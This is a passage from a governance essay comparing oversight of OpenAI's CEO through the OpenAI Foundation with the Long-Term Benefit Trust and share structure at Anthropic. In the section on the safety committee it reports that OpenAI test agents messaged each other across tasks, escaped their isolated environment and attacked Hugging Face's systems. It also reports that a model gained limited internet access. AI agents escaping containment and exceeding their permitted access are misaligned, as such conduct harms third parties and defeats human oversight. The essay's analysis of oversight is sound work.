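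Co-option is a much less useful measure for Anthropic. Amodei has been chief executive since the company's founding, so every director except the founders counts as co-opted, and will for as long as he stays. A director whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elected against his wishes would count the same as an old friend he had picked. The study's most useful comparison, between directors who hired the chief executive and directors who came later, can't be made at Anthropic, because no board hired Amodei. To judge the independence of its directors, one has to look at who chose them and who can remove them.

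### Boards that leave the chief executive out

Almost every large American company has its chief executive on the board, so studies of them can't show what happens without the chief executive there. Practice varies more in New Zealand, where about 70% of the companies in Li and Roberts' working paper *CEO Board Membership* (2018) had the chief executive on the board. Li and Roberts found that companies performed better with the chief executive on the board, especially if they were complex. This is probably the best direct evidence for giving the chief executive a seat. But larger and more complex companies were also more likely to do so, and statistical corrections for such differences may be incomplete.

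A chief executive's seat on the board also seems to affect pay. *Wolves in the Hen-House?*, a study of New Zealand companies from 1997 to 2005, found that chief executives who were not on the board received smaller raises that depended more on the company's results. Those who sat on the committee that set executives' pay got generous raises, and poor results did little to reduce them.

Nonprofit hospitals are a closer comparison for a mission-driven company because they earn large revenues while owing a duty to the public. *Non-Profit Hospital Governance, Conduct, and CEO Pay* (Kessler and Wygal, 2024) compared 1,744 American nonprofit hospitals between 2018 and 2022, adjusting for their location and other characteristics. Hospitals with the chief executive on the board charged privately insured patients more, had higher operating margins and paid the chief executive more. They also provided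 somewhat less service to low-income patients, but somewhat better care overall.

Kessler and Wygal judge that the harm probably outweighs the benefit of better care, but they caution that their figures don't establish cause. A hospital already more focused on revenue might be more inclined to give its chief executive a board seat. The pattern is still worrying for anyone who hopes that a nonprofit's managers will stick to its mission. Hospitals with the chief executive on the board did worse on service to the poor, which other studies find chief executives aren't rewarded for, and better on the things they are rewarded for.

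The study also shows why financial evidence is a poor guide to whether the chief executive should have a board seat. A seat appears to help a hospital when judged by operating margins alone, but the same result could count against the seat if the hospital earned those margins by charging more and treating fewer poor patients. Li and Roberts' finding that companies perform better with the chief executive on the board therefore can't settle whether Altman or Amodei should have a seat, and neither can the near-zero averages in the meta-analyses. The research on dismissals and pay is more relevant because it concerns how directors treat the person they oversee, but it is also mostly about whether they respond to poor financial results.

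Nonprofit boards may respond to little besides financial performance. *Control Without Ownership* (Lewellen, Phillips and Sertsios, 2025) found that nonprofit hospitals have larger boards than for-profit ones, with more employees and less industry expertise among the directors, and that their chief executives' pay and job security depend less on performance. According to a summary of the paper, pay and turnover followed the hospital's profits, but not patient satisfaction, deaths or readmissions. Hospitals at least count deaths and readmissions, whereas the directors of an AI company have no agreed measure of how safely it is run. Even if they removed the chief executive from the board, they would still have to decide what to judge him by.

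## How does the OpenAI Foundation oversee Altman today?

The OpenAI Foundation can restrain Sam Altman in two main ways. Its board can replace the directors of OpenAI Group, the company that employs him as chief executive, and its Safety and Security Committee can stop the company from releasing a model. Altman votes on the Foundation's board but not on the committee. The Foundation has eleven directors, counting appointments announced up to September 2026. Nine of them, including Altman, make up the entire board of OpenAI Group.

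### From one board to two

When four directors dismissed Altman in 2023, a single nonprofit board controlled all of OpenAI, including the subsidiary that ran its business. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end that control. The nonprofit would have become a charity for causes such as health care and education, with shares in the company but no special say over it. Under pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge. It completed the restructuring, known as the recapitalization, on October 28, 2025.

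In the restructuring, the Foundation received a 26% stake in OpenAI Group, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Its percentage has probably fallen since, because OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and AI safety advocates, calculates that the Foundation would hold about 22% if all that money bought new shares. Because the company's value has risen, that smaller stake would be worth roughly $190 billion.

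The Foundation appoints the company's directors through a special class of stock, Class N, which also gives it several vetoes. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, sell its main assets or issue more Class N stock. It also needs that approval to create other shares that can vote for directors, except in some acquisitions. The Foundation keeps these rights unless its own board decides to give up the stock.

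Other stockholders have some power to remove directors too. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), the company's charter lets a two-thirds vote of stockholders remove a director, but they can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. On a board of nine, that means three directors. Suppose that every share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its original 26% against a removal. The share of the remaining votes needed would be:

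66.7% ÷ 74% = 90%

Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% would then be enough to defeat the attempt. Investors are therefore unlikely to remove a director whom the Foundation supports, and the Foundation would choose the replacement anyway. This protects a director who votes to delay a profitable model, but it also protects Altman as long as he has the Foundation's support.

### What the attorneys general required

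The two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for 20 commitments, several of which limit Altman's role at OpenAI Group. In addition to the independent majority on its board, the company must have three committees made up entirely of independent directors, which cover audit and risk, pay, and nominations. Altman can't join any of them because he is an employee.

These limits apply only to the company's committees. The Foundation's board appoints the company's directors and fills its own vacancies, and the California agreement doesn't stop Altman from voting on those decisions.

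The company's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues, but OpenAI has not explained publicly how it decides which issues count. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, told the Associated Press that the committee's work goes beyond "existential concerns" to "the entire swath of safety and security issues", as Fortune (2025) reported. Those issues could include a chatbot that harms people's mental health. If the directors treat a decision as purely commercial, however, they may also consider the stockholders' profits.

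The Foundation must also give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a weakening of the Class N stock or a move of either headquarters out of the state. It must announce any important change to the committee's authority in advance. The table shows how far OpenAI had met the commitments that most directly affect the two boards.

| Commitment | Deadline | What the public knows |
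|---|---|---|
| A second director who serves only on the Foundation's board | Late October 2026 | Paul Christiano joined in September 2026 |
| A public report on the company's progress toward its mission | At least once a year | None by September 3, 2026; not confirmed since |
| An independent majority on the company's board | None stated | Altman is the only employee, but critics dispute the independence of others |
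| Three committees of independent directors | None stated | No public confirmation of their members by September 3, 2026 |
| Training for directors who serve on both boards | Once a year | No public confirmation, and none required |
| Meetings with California's attorney general | Twice a year for Foundation directors, quarterly for senior managers | Nothing about their content |

OpenAI met the deadline for the second director under Delaware's wording. The Delaware Department of Justice asked that at least two directors, including the committee's chair, not serve on the company's board. California's version is less clear because it calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair. OpenAI wrote that a second director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. Both phrases suggest that someone already on both boards would leave the company's. The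 Foundation recruited a newcomer instead, so whether this satisfies California depends on whether "current" refers to the date of the agreement or the date of the deadline. Critics have little reason to press the point, since Not For Private Gain had asked for a new director with relevant expertise.

The independent majority is harder to judge. Going by employment alone, eight of the company's nine directors are independent. Not For Private Gain lists five of those eight as having business ties to OpenAI or its market:

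- Bret Taylor's company, Sierra, builds chatbots with OpenAI's models.
- Adam D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a major OpenAI customer through its chatbot platform, Poe.
- David Vélez's Nubank and Robin Vince's BNY are also customers.
- Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centers.

If every such tie disqualified a director, only Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman would count as independent, two short of a majority. That test is probably too strict, since BNY can buy AI from another supplier and Vince has no obvious reason to fear Altman. Taylor and D'Angelo have more to lose from a quarrel with him, because their companies build products on OpenAI's models. By September 2026, OpenAI Group's board had not published the standard it uses to decide which ties matter.

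### The Safety and Security Committee

The committee originally advised the board, and Altman was a member. OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, with Taylor as chair and D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman as the other members. Nakasone joined in June. In September 2024 the board gave the committee more authority, Kolter took over as chair, and Taylor and Altman left. Christiano joined in September 2026, bringing the committee to five members if nobody else has left.

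Three of those five (D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman) also sit on the company's board. The California agreement bars only the committee's chair from that board. It would not prevent the Foundation's directors from putting Altman back on the committee as an ordinary member.

The committee oversees the company's safety and security practices in developing and releasing models. It can require changes and can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk limits. A contract between the Foundation and the company is supposed to give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. By September 2026, OpenAI had published neither that contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. The public conditions mention halting releases but not halting training or internal tests. The committee's power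 may well extend to both, since it oversees development, but outsiders can't confirm this from the published documents.

Inside the company, a group of employees called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards and whether those safeguards are sufficient. The group works under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rulebook for severe risks. As of early September 2026, OpenAI had not updated the rulebook since April 2025, so the rulebook did not describe the committee's place in the Foundation or the power to halt releases, which OpenAI had confirmed to the attorneys general.

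Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He must receive whatever its directors regularly receive, along with any other information they get about safety and security. These rights only ensure that he knows as much as the directors do, so if managers keep a problem from them, he may not hear about it either.

The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no sign in September 2026 that they had staff of their own. The Foundation hadn't appointed a chief executive either. OpenAI Group must provide the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board has the final word, so it can get the committee more staff if needed.

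Testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit, Taylor called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, which the company does carry out. But his description understated the Foundation's role, since the board he chairs has a committee that can stop any release.

### What the committee decided and what management decided

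The best evidence that the committee uses its power comes from Kolter, who testified in the same case on May 12, 2026. He said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of a model, that its requests for more information had caused delays on many other occasions, and that he had met no pushback. His testimony partly answers Robert Weissman's complaint in 2025 that the nonprofit had never visibly imposed its values on the business. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Management also seems to have accepted the delays readily, so they don't show what would happen if Altman objected.

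A harder case came that summer. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain's account describes several earlier warnings:

1. In May, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance.
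2. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required".
3. On July 4, agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

About 700 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible.

Employees made these decisions, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the warnings. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation. Either its members knew in June and let the tests continue, or nobody had told them and their authority over "model development" was of little use.

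On August 18, OpenAI announced that it was slowing its work on new models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might be capable of extremely serious cyberattacks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused training its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28.

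OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, confirmed that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the first to do so. It also set out safeguards for the model's release, which followed within days. The committee had the final say over new models, including this one, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news report. The committee therefore presumably allowed the release, less than two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents by then.

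A second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after one of them gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that on September 28, during this pause, the company confirmed it would not release a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Sunil (2026), in *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*, attributed the decision to problems found in internal tests. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, gave the explanation.

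OpenAI presented both pauses and the cancellation as company decisions, and the committee's role, if it had one, remains unclear. Managers may have withdrawn GPT-6.1 Astra because they expected the committee to refuse it, in which case the committee influenced the decision without voting. Or the company's safety staff may have persuaded management. Either way, OpenAI gave up a planned release for safety reasons, which counts in its favor. But the Foundation's independence matters most when Altman wants to release a model and the committee doesn't, and nobody has shown that this happened here.

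In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, asked the committee and two advisory bodies for help. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They denied leaking to the press and said their work with outside safety groups had followed the rules at the time. This is only their side of the dispute. Management normally handles dismissals, but the committee has reason to care because frightened researchers are less likely to warn it about a model.

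### How many votes would it take to dismiss Altman?

Removing Altman in 2023 took four votes on a board of six. There are now two boards. The following count assumes that every director votes, a simple majority decides, and Altman votes against his own removal.

OpenAI Group's board employs Altman and can dismiss him as chief executive. It has nine members, so five of the other eight would have to vote against him. They couldn't remove him from the board, because only the Foundation or two-thirds of the stockholders can do that.

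Six of the Foundation's eleven directors could vote to remove Altman from the company's board, and probably from the Foundation's too. They could also replace company directors who refused to dismiss him as chief executive. But only Kolter and Christiano serve on the Foundation's board alone, so at least four of the six would also be company directors.

| Company directors against Altman | Foundation-only directors against him | Vote on the company's board | Vote on the Foundation's board | Result |
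|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 of 9, fails | 5 of 11, fails | He stays |
| 4 | 1 | 4 of 9, fails | 5 of 11, fails | He stays |
| 4 | 2 | 4 of 9, fails | 6 of 11, passes | The Foundation can change the company's board, which can then dismiss him |
| 5 | 0 | 5 of 9, passes | 5 of 11, fails | He loses his job but keeps both board seats |
| 5 | 1 | 5 of 9, passes | 6 of 11, passes | He can lose his job and both seats |

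The Foundation's power to replace directors would therefore decide whether Altman keeps his job only if exactly four of the other company directors want him out and Kolter and Christiano both agree. Those six could give his seat on the company's board to someone who shared their view, providing the fifth vote needed to dismiss him. Five company directors could dismiss him without the Foundation, and if only three wanted him out, there would be no majority for it on the Foundation's board.

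Unlike in 2023, Altman's presence on the boards doesn't change how many votes a majority requires. If he left both, the company's board would have eight members, and a dismissal would still take five votes. The Foundation's board would have ten members, and a majority would still be six.

It would be harder to surprise him, however. The directors in 2023 didn't need to meet, but under the Delaware Code the board of a company with stockholders can act in writing only if every director consents. To act without Altman's consent, OpenAI Group's board would have to meet, and it would normally have to tell him beforehand. The Foundation has no stockholders, so a majority of its directors may still be able to act in writing if it kept the old bylaw.

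California's 21-day notice rule doesn't cover dismissing a chief executive or replacing directors. Delaware requires advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might include replacing most of a board. Even so, the directors' hardest task would probably be keeping staff and investors on their side after a vote to dismiss Altman, which their predecessors failed to do.

### Does one group oversee itself?

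Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition of more than 60 organizations that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, asked whether the Foundation was a real one or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) quotes him and several other nonprofit leaders who doubt that almost the same group of people can both run a charity and supervise the business it controls.

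Not For Private Gain makes this argument in more detail. The nine owe their loyalty to the mission and the public as directors of the Foundation, but as directors of OpenAI Group they must also consider stockholders' profits, except on safety and security. If they think mainly as company directors, the Foundation's power to replace them is "effectively meaningless". That power would mainly strengthen them against large investors such as Microsoft, much as special voting shares do for founders of ordinary companies.

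OpenAI defends sharing directors between the Foundation and the company as a way to avoid fragmented governance and keep the mission and the business moving together. Its *Built to benefit everyone* describes the result as "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". Taylor has added that when the company does well, the Foundation's shares are worth more and it has more to spend on charity.

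The overlap has practical advantages. Parent companies often put their own people on a subsidiary's board, and directors who attend the company's meetings know more about the business than separate charity trustees would. But Taylor's point about money doesn't resolve the critics' concern, because the Foundation's financial stake gives its directors another reason to favor growth. Delaying a successful product could reduce what the charity can spend, and the warrant pays out only if the company's shares rise more than tenfold.

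The attorneys general tried to address these mixed loyalties with the mission-only rule and yearly training on directors' duties. Outside lawyers give the training with OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer, who works for the company Altman runs. The training may help directors who want to keep their roles separate, but they still have to judge for themselves whether they are doing so.

The critics' charge is weakest on model releases. Altman isn't on the safety committee, its chair doesn't sit on the company's board, and it has delayed releases at least twice. The charge is much stronger on matters outside safety, such as Altman's pay or a deal with a business he partly owns. The committee has no clear authority over those matters, and nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. To overrule that board, a majority of the Foundation's directors would have to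 be willing to reverse a decision that they or their colleagues made.

### What a stock listing could change

OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. Going public wouldn't by itself end the Foundation's control, because the Class N stock would still carry the sole right to appoint directors. If investors wanted that right weakened, the Foundation's board would have to agree and give California 21 days' notice. Nine of that board's eleven current members are also directors of the company seeking to list.

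Issuing new shares would shrink the Foundation's percentage and make it somewhat easier for other stockholders to remove directors. If the Foundation's stake fell to 15%, the others would need about 78% of the votes it doesn't hold, compared with 90% at its original stake. That would still be hard to get, particularly when many small investors don't vote.

If OpenAI Group listed its shares, the stock exchange's independence rules might add little. Since the Foundation chooses all the directors, OpenAI Group would probably count as a controlled company and could avoid the requirement for an independent majority. It would still have to meet the attorneys general's conditions, which would be stricter than the exchange's. If its board also found that its directors met the exchange's tests, those directors would gain the presumption of independence that Delaware courts now give directors of listed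 companies.

A listing would make parts of the present arrangement easier to examine. Listed companies must identify their independent directors, name the members of their main committees and disclose large deals with directors' businesses. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI for much of this information, and for confirmation that the committee's contractual rights will survive a listing.

The committee would probably also come under more pressure at a listed company. When it delays a model now, investors may never learn about it. After a listing, news of a serious delay could lower the share price within minutes, and employees who owned shares would immediately see their value fall. The committee would still have to consider only the mission, but it would need those employees' cooperation.

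## How independent of its founders is Anthropic's board?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from Anthropic's board, elects four of the seven directors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has no vote in the trust, and the four directors it elects could dismiss him even if the other three objected. But Amodei and six other co-founders choose those other three, and with the employees' support they can overrule the trust. At OpenAI, the directors choose their own successors, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, votes with them.

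### The trustees

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023. It wrote that year that it wanted the trustees to ensure the company's leaders had reason to check future models for catastrophic risks, rather than putting speed to market above everything else. The trustees are supposed to do this mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic's prospectus, the document describing the company to investors before it sells them shares, states that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy.

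Three of the first five trustees ran charities, one headed the research organization RAND, and the fifth was Paul Christiano, now at the OpenAI Foundation. Only Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust, was still a trustee when Anthropic filed to go public on October 26, 2026. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names three other trustees: Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; the former central banker Ben Bernanke; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. The fifth position was vacant. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar whose appointment Anthropic had also announced, was not among those named.

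When Fontaine joined, Anthropic said the sitting trustees chose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic". Under the final prospectus, according to Zinner, they appoint trustees by majority vote and must give advance notice to the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which the trust can renew without limit.

Anthropic can't veto a trustee, but it hears about each candidate early enough to object. The four trustees may well listen to an objection, because they want a good working relationship with the company. Terms are also short, so a trustee who annoys the others could lose the seat within a year, though Amodei has no say in renewals.

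None of the four has a known financial tie to Amodei. Stubbs previously advised Harvard on generative AI and helped staff and students in its largest faculty get access to leading models, including Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). That work is a weak reason to doubt his independence.

The trustees' expertise is more open to criticism. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the trust as having expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". Fontaine, Bernanke and Shah cover the last three, but unlike Christiano, none of the four trustees has made a career in AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

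Anthropic's trustees have to judge whether a candidate for director can stand up to a chief executive. Bernanke's experience is useful for that, because he ran the Federal Reserve, which regularly has to do unpopular things. Even if trustees don't evaluate models themselves, as Anthropic could argue, they also have to judge whether a candidate would recognize a dangerous model, or at least know whom to ask. The three trustee-appointed directors in office in October 2026 came from a streaming company, corporate finance and a drug company.

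### From one seat to four

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the trust's design, explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the trust's right to elect directors would grow in stages, reaching three of the board's five seats. The charter set the final stage for May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first.

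Anthropic had raised about $13.7 billion by November 2024. Unless the board was slow to make its determination, the trust could probably have elected a majority during 2025. It didn't have a majority until April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic announced that "Trust-appointed directors now make up a majority of the Board." By then the trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats.

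The trust's directors held a majority for a few weeks. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, which left three of the trust's directors and three others. His seat was still empty on October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong.

There are innocent explanations for the delay. The trustees work part-time, and many people who understand AI well enough to be useful directors work for Anthropic's competitors, suppliers or customers. (loops presumes that Kreps himself left because of a conflict of interest.) Still, electing directors is the trust's main formal power, and an empty seat leaves the trust without its majority on the board. The trust left this seat empty for at least four months while Anthropic prepared one of the largest share sales in history.

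The trust also has a right to advance notice of certain actions, which, according to loops, include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of Anthropic's shares. This right doesn't let the trustees veto an action, but they can alert or replace their directors before the company acts. The Swiss magazine Bilanz, which carried a Wall Street Journal article in German, went further. Its *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) described an opaque trust that can stop company decisions. Given the limits in the prospectus, the trustees would usually have to stop a decision through the board.

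### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. When the sale closed the next day, Anthropic (2026) announced that buyers had paid about $119.5 billion, including $26 billion from seven technology companies for shares without ordinary votes. The company now has five classes of common stock, which separate voting power almost completely from ownership.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
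|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other shareholders | General matters, with one vote per share but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the total, including three board seats | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A limited set of matters | No |
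| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

Classes F and T consist of one share each. Selling more stock to the public doesn't dilute either of them. Holders of Class A shares, the prospectus warns, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that goes to a shareholder vote. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price of $83. The seven together own about a tenth of the company:

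7 × 240 million = 1.68 billion shares, out of roughly 17 billion

All seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock. That would reduce their combined stake to about 2%, but the Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the vote.

Dario Amodei doesn't control the Class F share alone. It belongs to a company whose members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ben Mann is not a member, although Anthropic says it is "still fair" to call him a co-founder (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). A majority of the members decides how to vote the share. With all seven in place, a majority is four, so Dario Amodei needs the votes of three other members, or two besides his sister Daniela.

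If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A serious disagreement among the founders would therefore let outside shareholders decide. The Class F share ceases to exist once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

Two charities that own Anthropic stock have given Amodei irrevocable proxies to vote their shares, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). These votes count within the 49.9%, so they add little while the founders agree. They could matter if the founders were deadlocked and the Class A votes decided the outcome.

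Anthropic's structure is unusual because its founders hold most of the general vote but can't use it to elect most of the board. Special voting shares for founders are common at technology companies. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, shares of technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have lagged by 2.4 points. The extra votes may not have caused the better returns, since founders of unusually promising companies can demand better terms. Share prices are also weak evidence of whether a founder kept a promise to the public.

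### The board, seat by seat

The table shows the board as loops described it on October 7, 2026, before the listing, and who has elected each seat since then.

| Director | Position | Who elected the seat before the listing | Who elects it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive and co-founder | Common shareholders | General vote, which the founders control |
| Daniela Amodei | President, co-founder and chair of the board | Common shareholders | General vote, which the founders control |
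| Yasmin Razavi | Partner at Spark Capital, an investor in Anthropic | Holders of voting preferred stock | General vote, which the founders control |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix, lead independent director | The trust | The trust |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | The trust | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis | The trust | The trust |
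| Vacant | | The trust | The trust |

Razavi's seat changed the most. Before the listing, investors who held preferred stock chose who filled it, so she didn't need the founders' approval to stay. The founders' share now carries a majority of the vote for that seat, so Amodei and his co-founders can decide whether she gets another term, though she may be just as willing to disagree with him as she was before.

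The trust's directors have the protection that Helen Marsh, the director in the hypothetical case, needed. Ordinarily, only the trust can elect or remove them, so the founders' 50.1% does not threaten their seats. However, Zinner adds that one of the trust's four board seats requires additional approval. If that approval must come from outside the trust, the trustees can freely choose only three of the seven directors.

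Daniela Amodei leads the board's meetings and works for her brother, so she would find it hard to run an impartial discussion of his performance. A lead independent director is the usual remedy when an insider is chair. Hastings can gather the outside directors without the Amodeis, and he doesn't need the founders' votes to keep his seat. But he can't give orders to management, and his influence depends a good deal on whether the other outside directors want to meet.

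Anthropic counts as a controlled company, which exempts it from Nasdaq's requirement that independent directors choose board candidates. It used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating and governance committee. Her membership has little effect on who wins a seat, because the trust elects four directors and the founders' share decides the other three, whatever the committee recommends. More important, the trust gives the committee advance notice of new trustees, so she can learn who may soon be choosing most of her fellow directors and can raise objections.

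Neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei can join the audit committee, which needs at least three members. In October, only four directors were not Anthropic employees: Razavi, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan. These four have to check the accounts, evaluate the chief executive and follow the safety of new models, all part-time.

### Could the board dismiss Amodei?

Under Delaware's default rules, a board can act if enough directors attend to fill a majority of all its seats, and a motion passes if most of those present vote for it. Anthropic's board has seven seats, so four directors must attend. The table assumes that Anthropic keeps these rules, that the trust's directors all want to dismiss Amodei and that no other director does.

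| Trust's seats filled | Who attends | Votes needed | Votes to dismiss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | All seven directors | 4 | 4 | He is out |
| 4 | Only the trust's four | 3 | 4 | He is out |
| 3 | All six directors | 4 | 3 | He stays |
| 3 | Everyone except Dario Amodei | 3 | 3 | He is out |
| 3 | Only the trust's three | No valid meeting | | He stays |

When the board is full, the trust's directors can dismiss the chief executive without the other directors' votes. They can meet even if the others refuse to attend, provided they have followed the rules on notice. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI's outside directors needed the chief scientist's vote to dismiss their chief executive.

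With one of the trust's seats empty, its three directors need a fourth vote to remove Dario Amodei as chief executive. That vote would most likely have to come from Razavi, whose seat the founders now have the power to fill. Without it, the three could succeed only if Amodei missed the meeting. He might choose to do so, but Delaware law doesn't require it, and attending would save his job. The Amodeis and Razavi could also prevent the meeting by all staying away, which would leave the trust's directors one short of a quorum.

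The trustees can fix this by filling the seat. They can also replace one of their directors who won't vote to dismiss Amodei, though the extra approval required for one seat might prevent this. Determined trustees could therefore assemble a majority against Amodei over a few weeks without persuading anyone who works for him. At the OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, most of the people who can replace the company's directors are also directors of the company. Zinner describes Anthropic's trustees as a separate body from its board, so they don't have to judge their own decisions.

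If the board dismissed Amodei as chief executive, he would remain a director because the founders control the general vote that elects him. His successor would face him at board meetings, which his sister would still chair unless the board replaced her. The other five members of the founders' company would also keep their votes. Any plan to remove Amodei would need some of them to accept it, or at least not to organize against it.

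### What a tied vote does

According to loops, Anthropic's charter before the listing allowed the chief executive to break a tied board vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. The listing came with a new charter, so this rule may no longer exist.

The tie-break was never much use for saving his own job. The exception should have stopped him from using it in a vote on his dismissal, because he plainly has a personal interest in the outcome. He wouldn't have needed it anyway, since a motion to dismiss him would fail with only three votes out of six.

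The tie-breaking vote would have helped Dario Amodei far more in an ordinary disagreement. Suppose the trust's directors want to delay a new model for three months, and the Amodeis and Razavi want to release it. On a full board, the delay passes four to three. With one of the trust's seats vacant, the vote is three to three, and under the old charter Dario Amodei could break the tie in favor of release, in effect voting twice. His $20 billion in stock probably wouldn't have counted as a conflict, since every other shareholder would also gain from a successful release.

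If the new charter dropped the tie-break, a tied motion fails, so the result depends on what the motion proposes. Management can go ahead after a tie on a motion to delay the model, but has to wait after a tie on a motion to approve the release, though only if the release needs board approval. Requiring the board to approve major releases would therefore protect a cautious half of the board much better than the power to propose a delay.

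### Who can overrule the trust?

From the start, Anthropic allowed for the trust turning out badly. In 2023, it described "failsafe" provisions that would let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained seats. Morley and colleagues described the same arrangement.

Letting a supermajority of stockholders override the trust is reasonable, because the trust is untested and its members choose one another. If the trustees became incompetent or pursued a private cause, nobody else could vote them out. But Anthropic didn't publish the size of the supermajority, and critics thought it might be low enough to make the trust ineffective. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders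 disliked.

Some of that secrecy lasted until the listing. The charter was public by early October 2026, and loops found no way in it for shareholders to override the trust. The charter allowed the trust's stock to become ordinary stock, but only with the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several classes of shares. loops inferred that the override must be in the trust agreement, which was still private. A voting agreement that might bind the trust's choice of directors was also private.

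On October 26, Anthropic attached the trust agreement and the founders' agreement to its filing. Rijo noted that the company blacked out large parts of its commercial contracts. Critics can now examine the terms of the trust agreement, but they had to wait more than three years for it. Anthropic released it after applying to sell shares, when securities law already required extensive disclosure.

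Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees would presumably vote through their new Class E stock, which Popular AI says carries a vote on "specified protections". So neither the founders nor the staff can abolish or weaken the trust by themselves.

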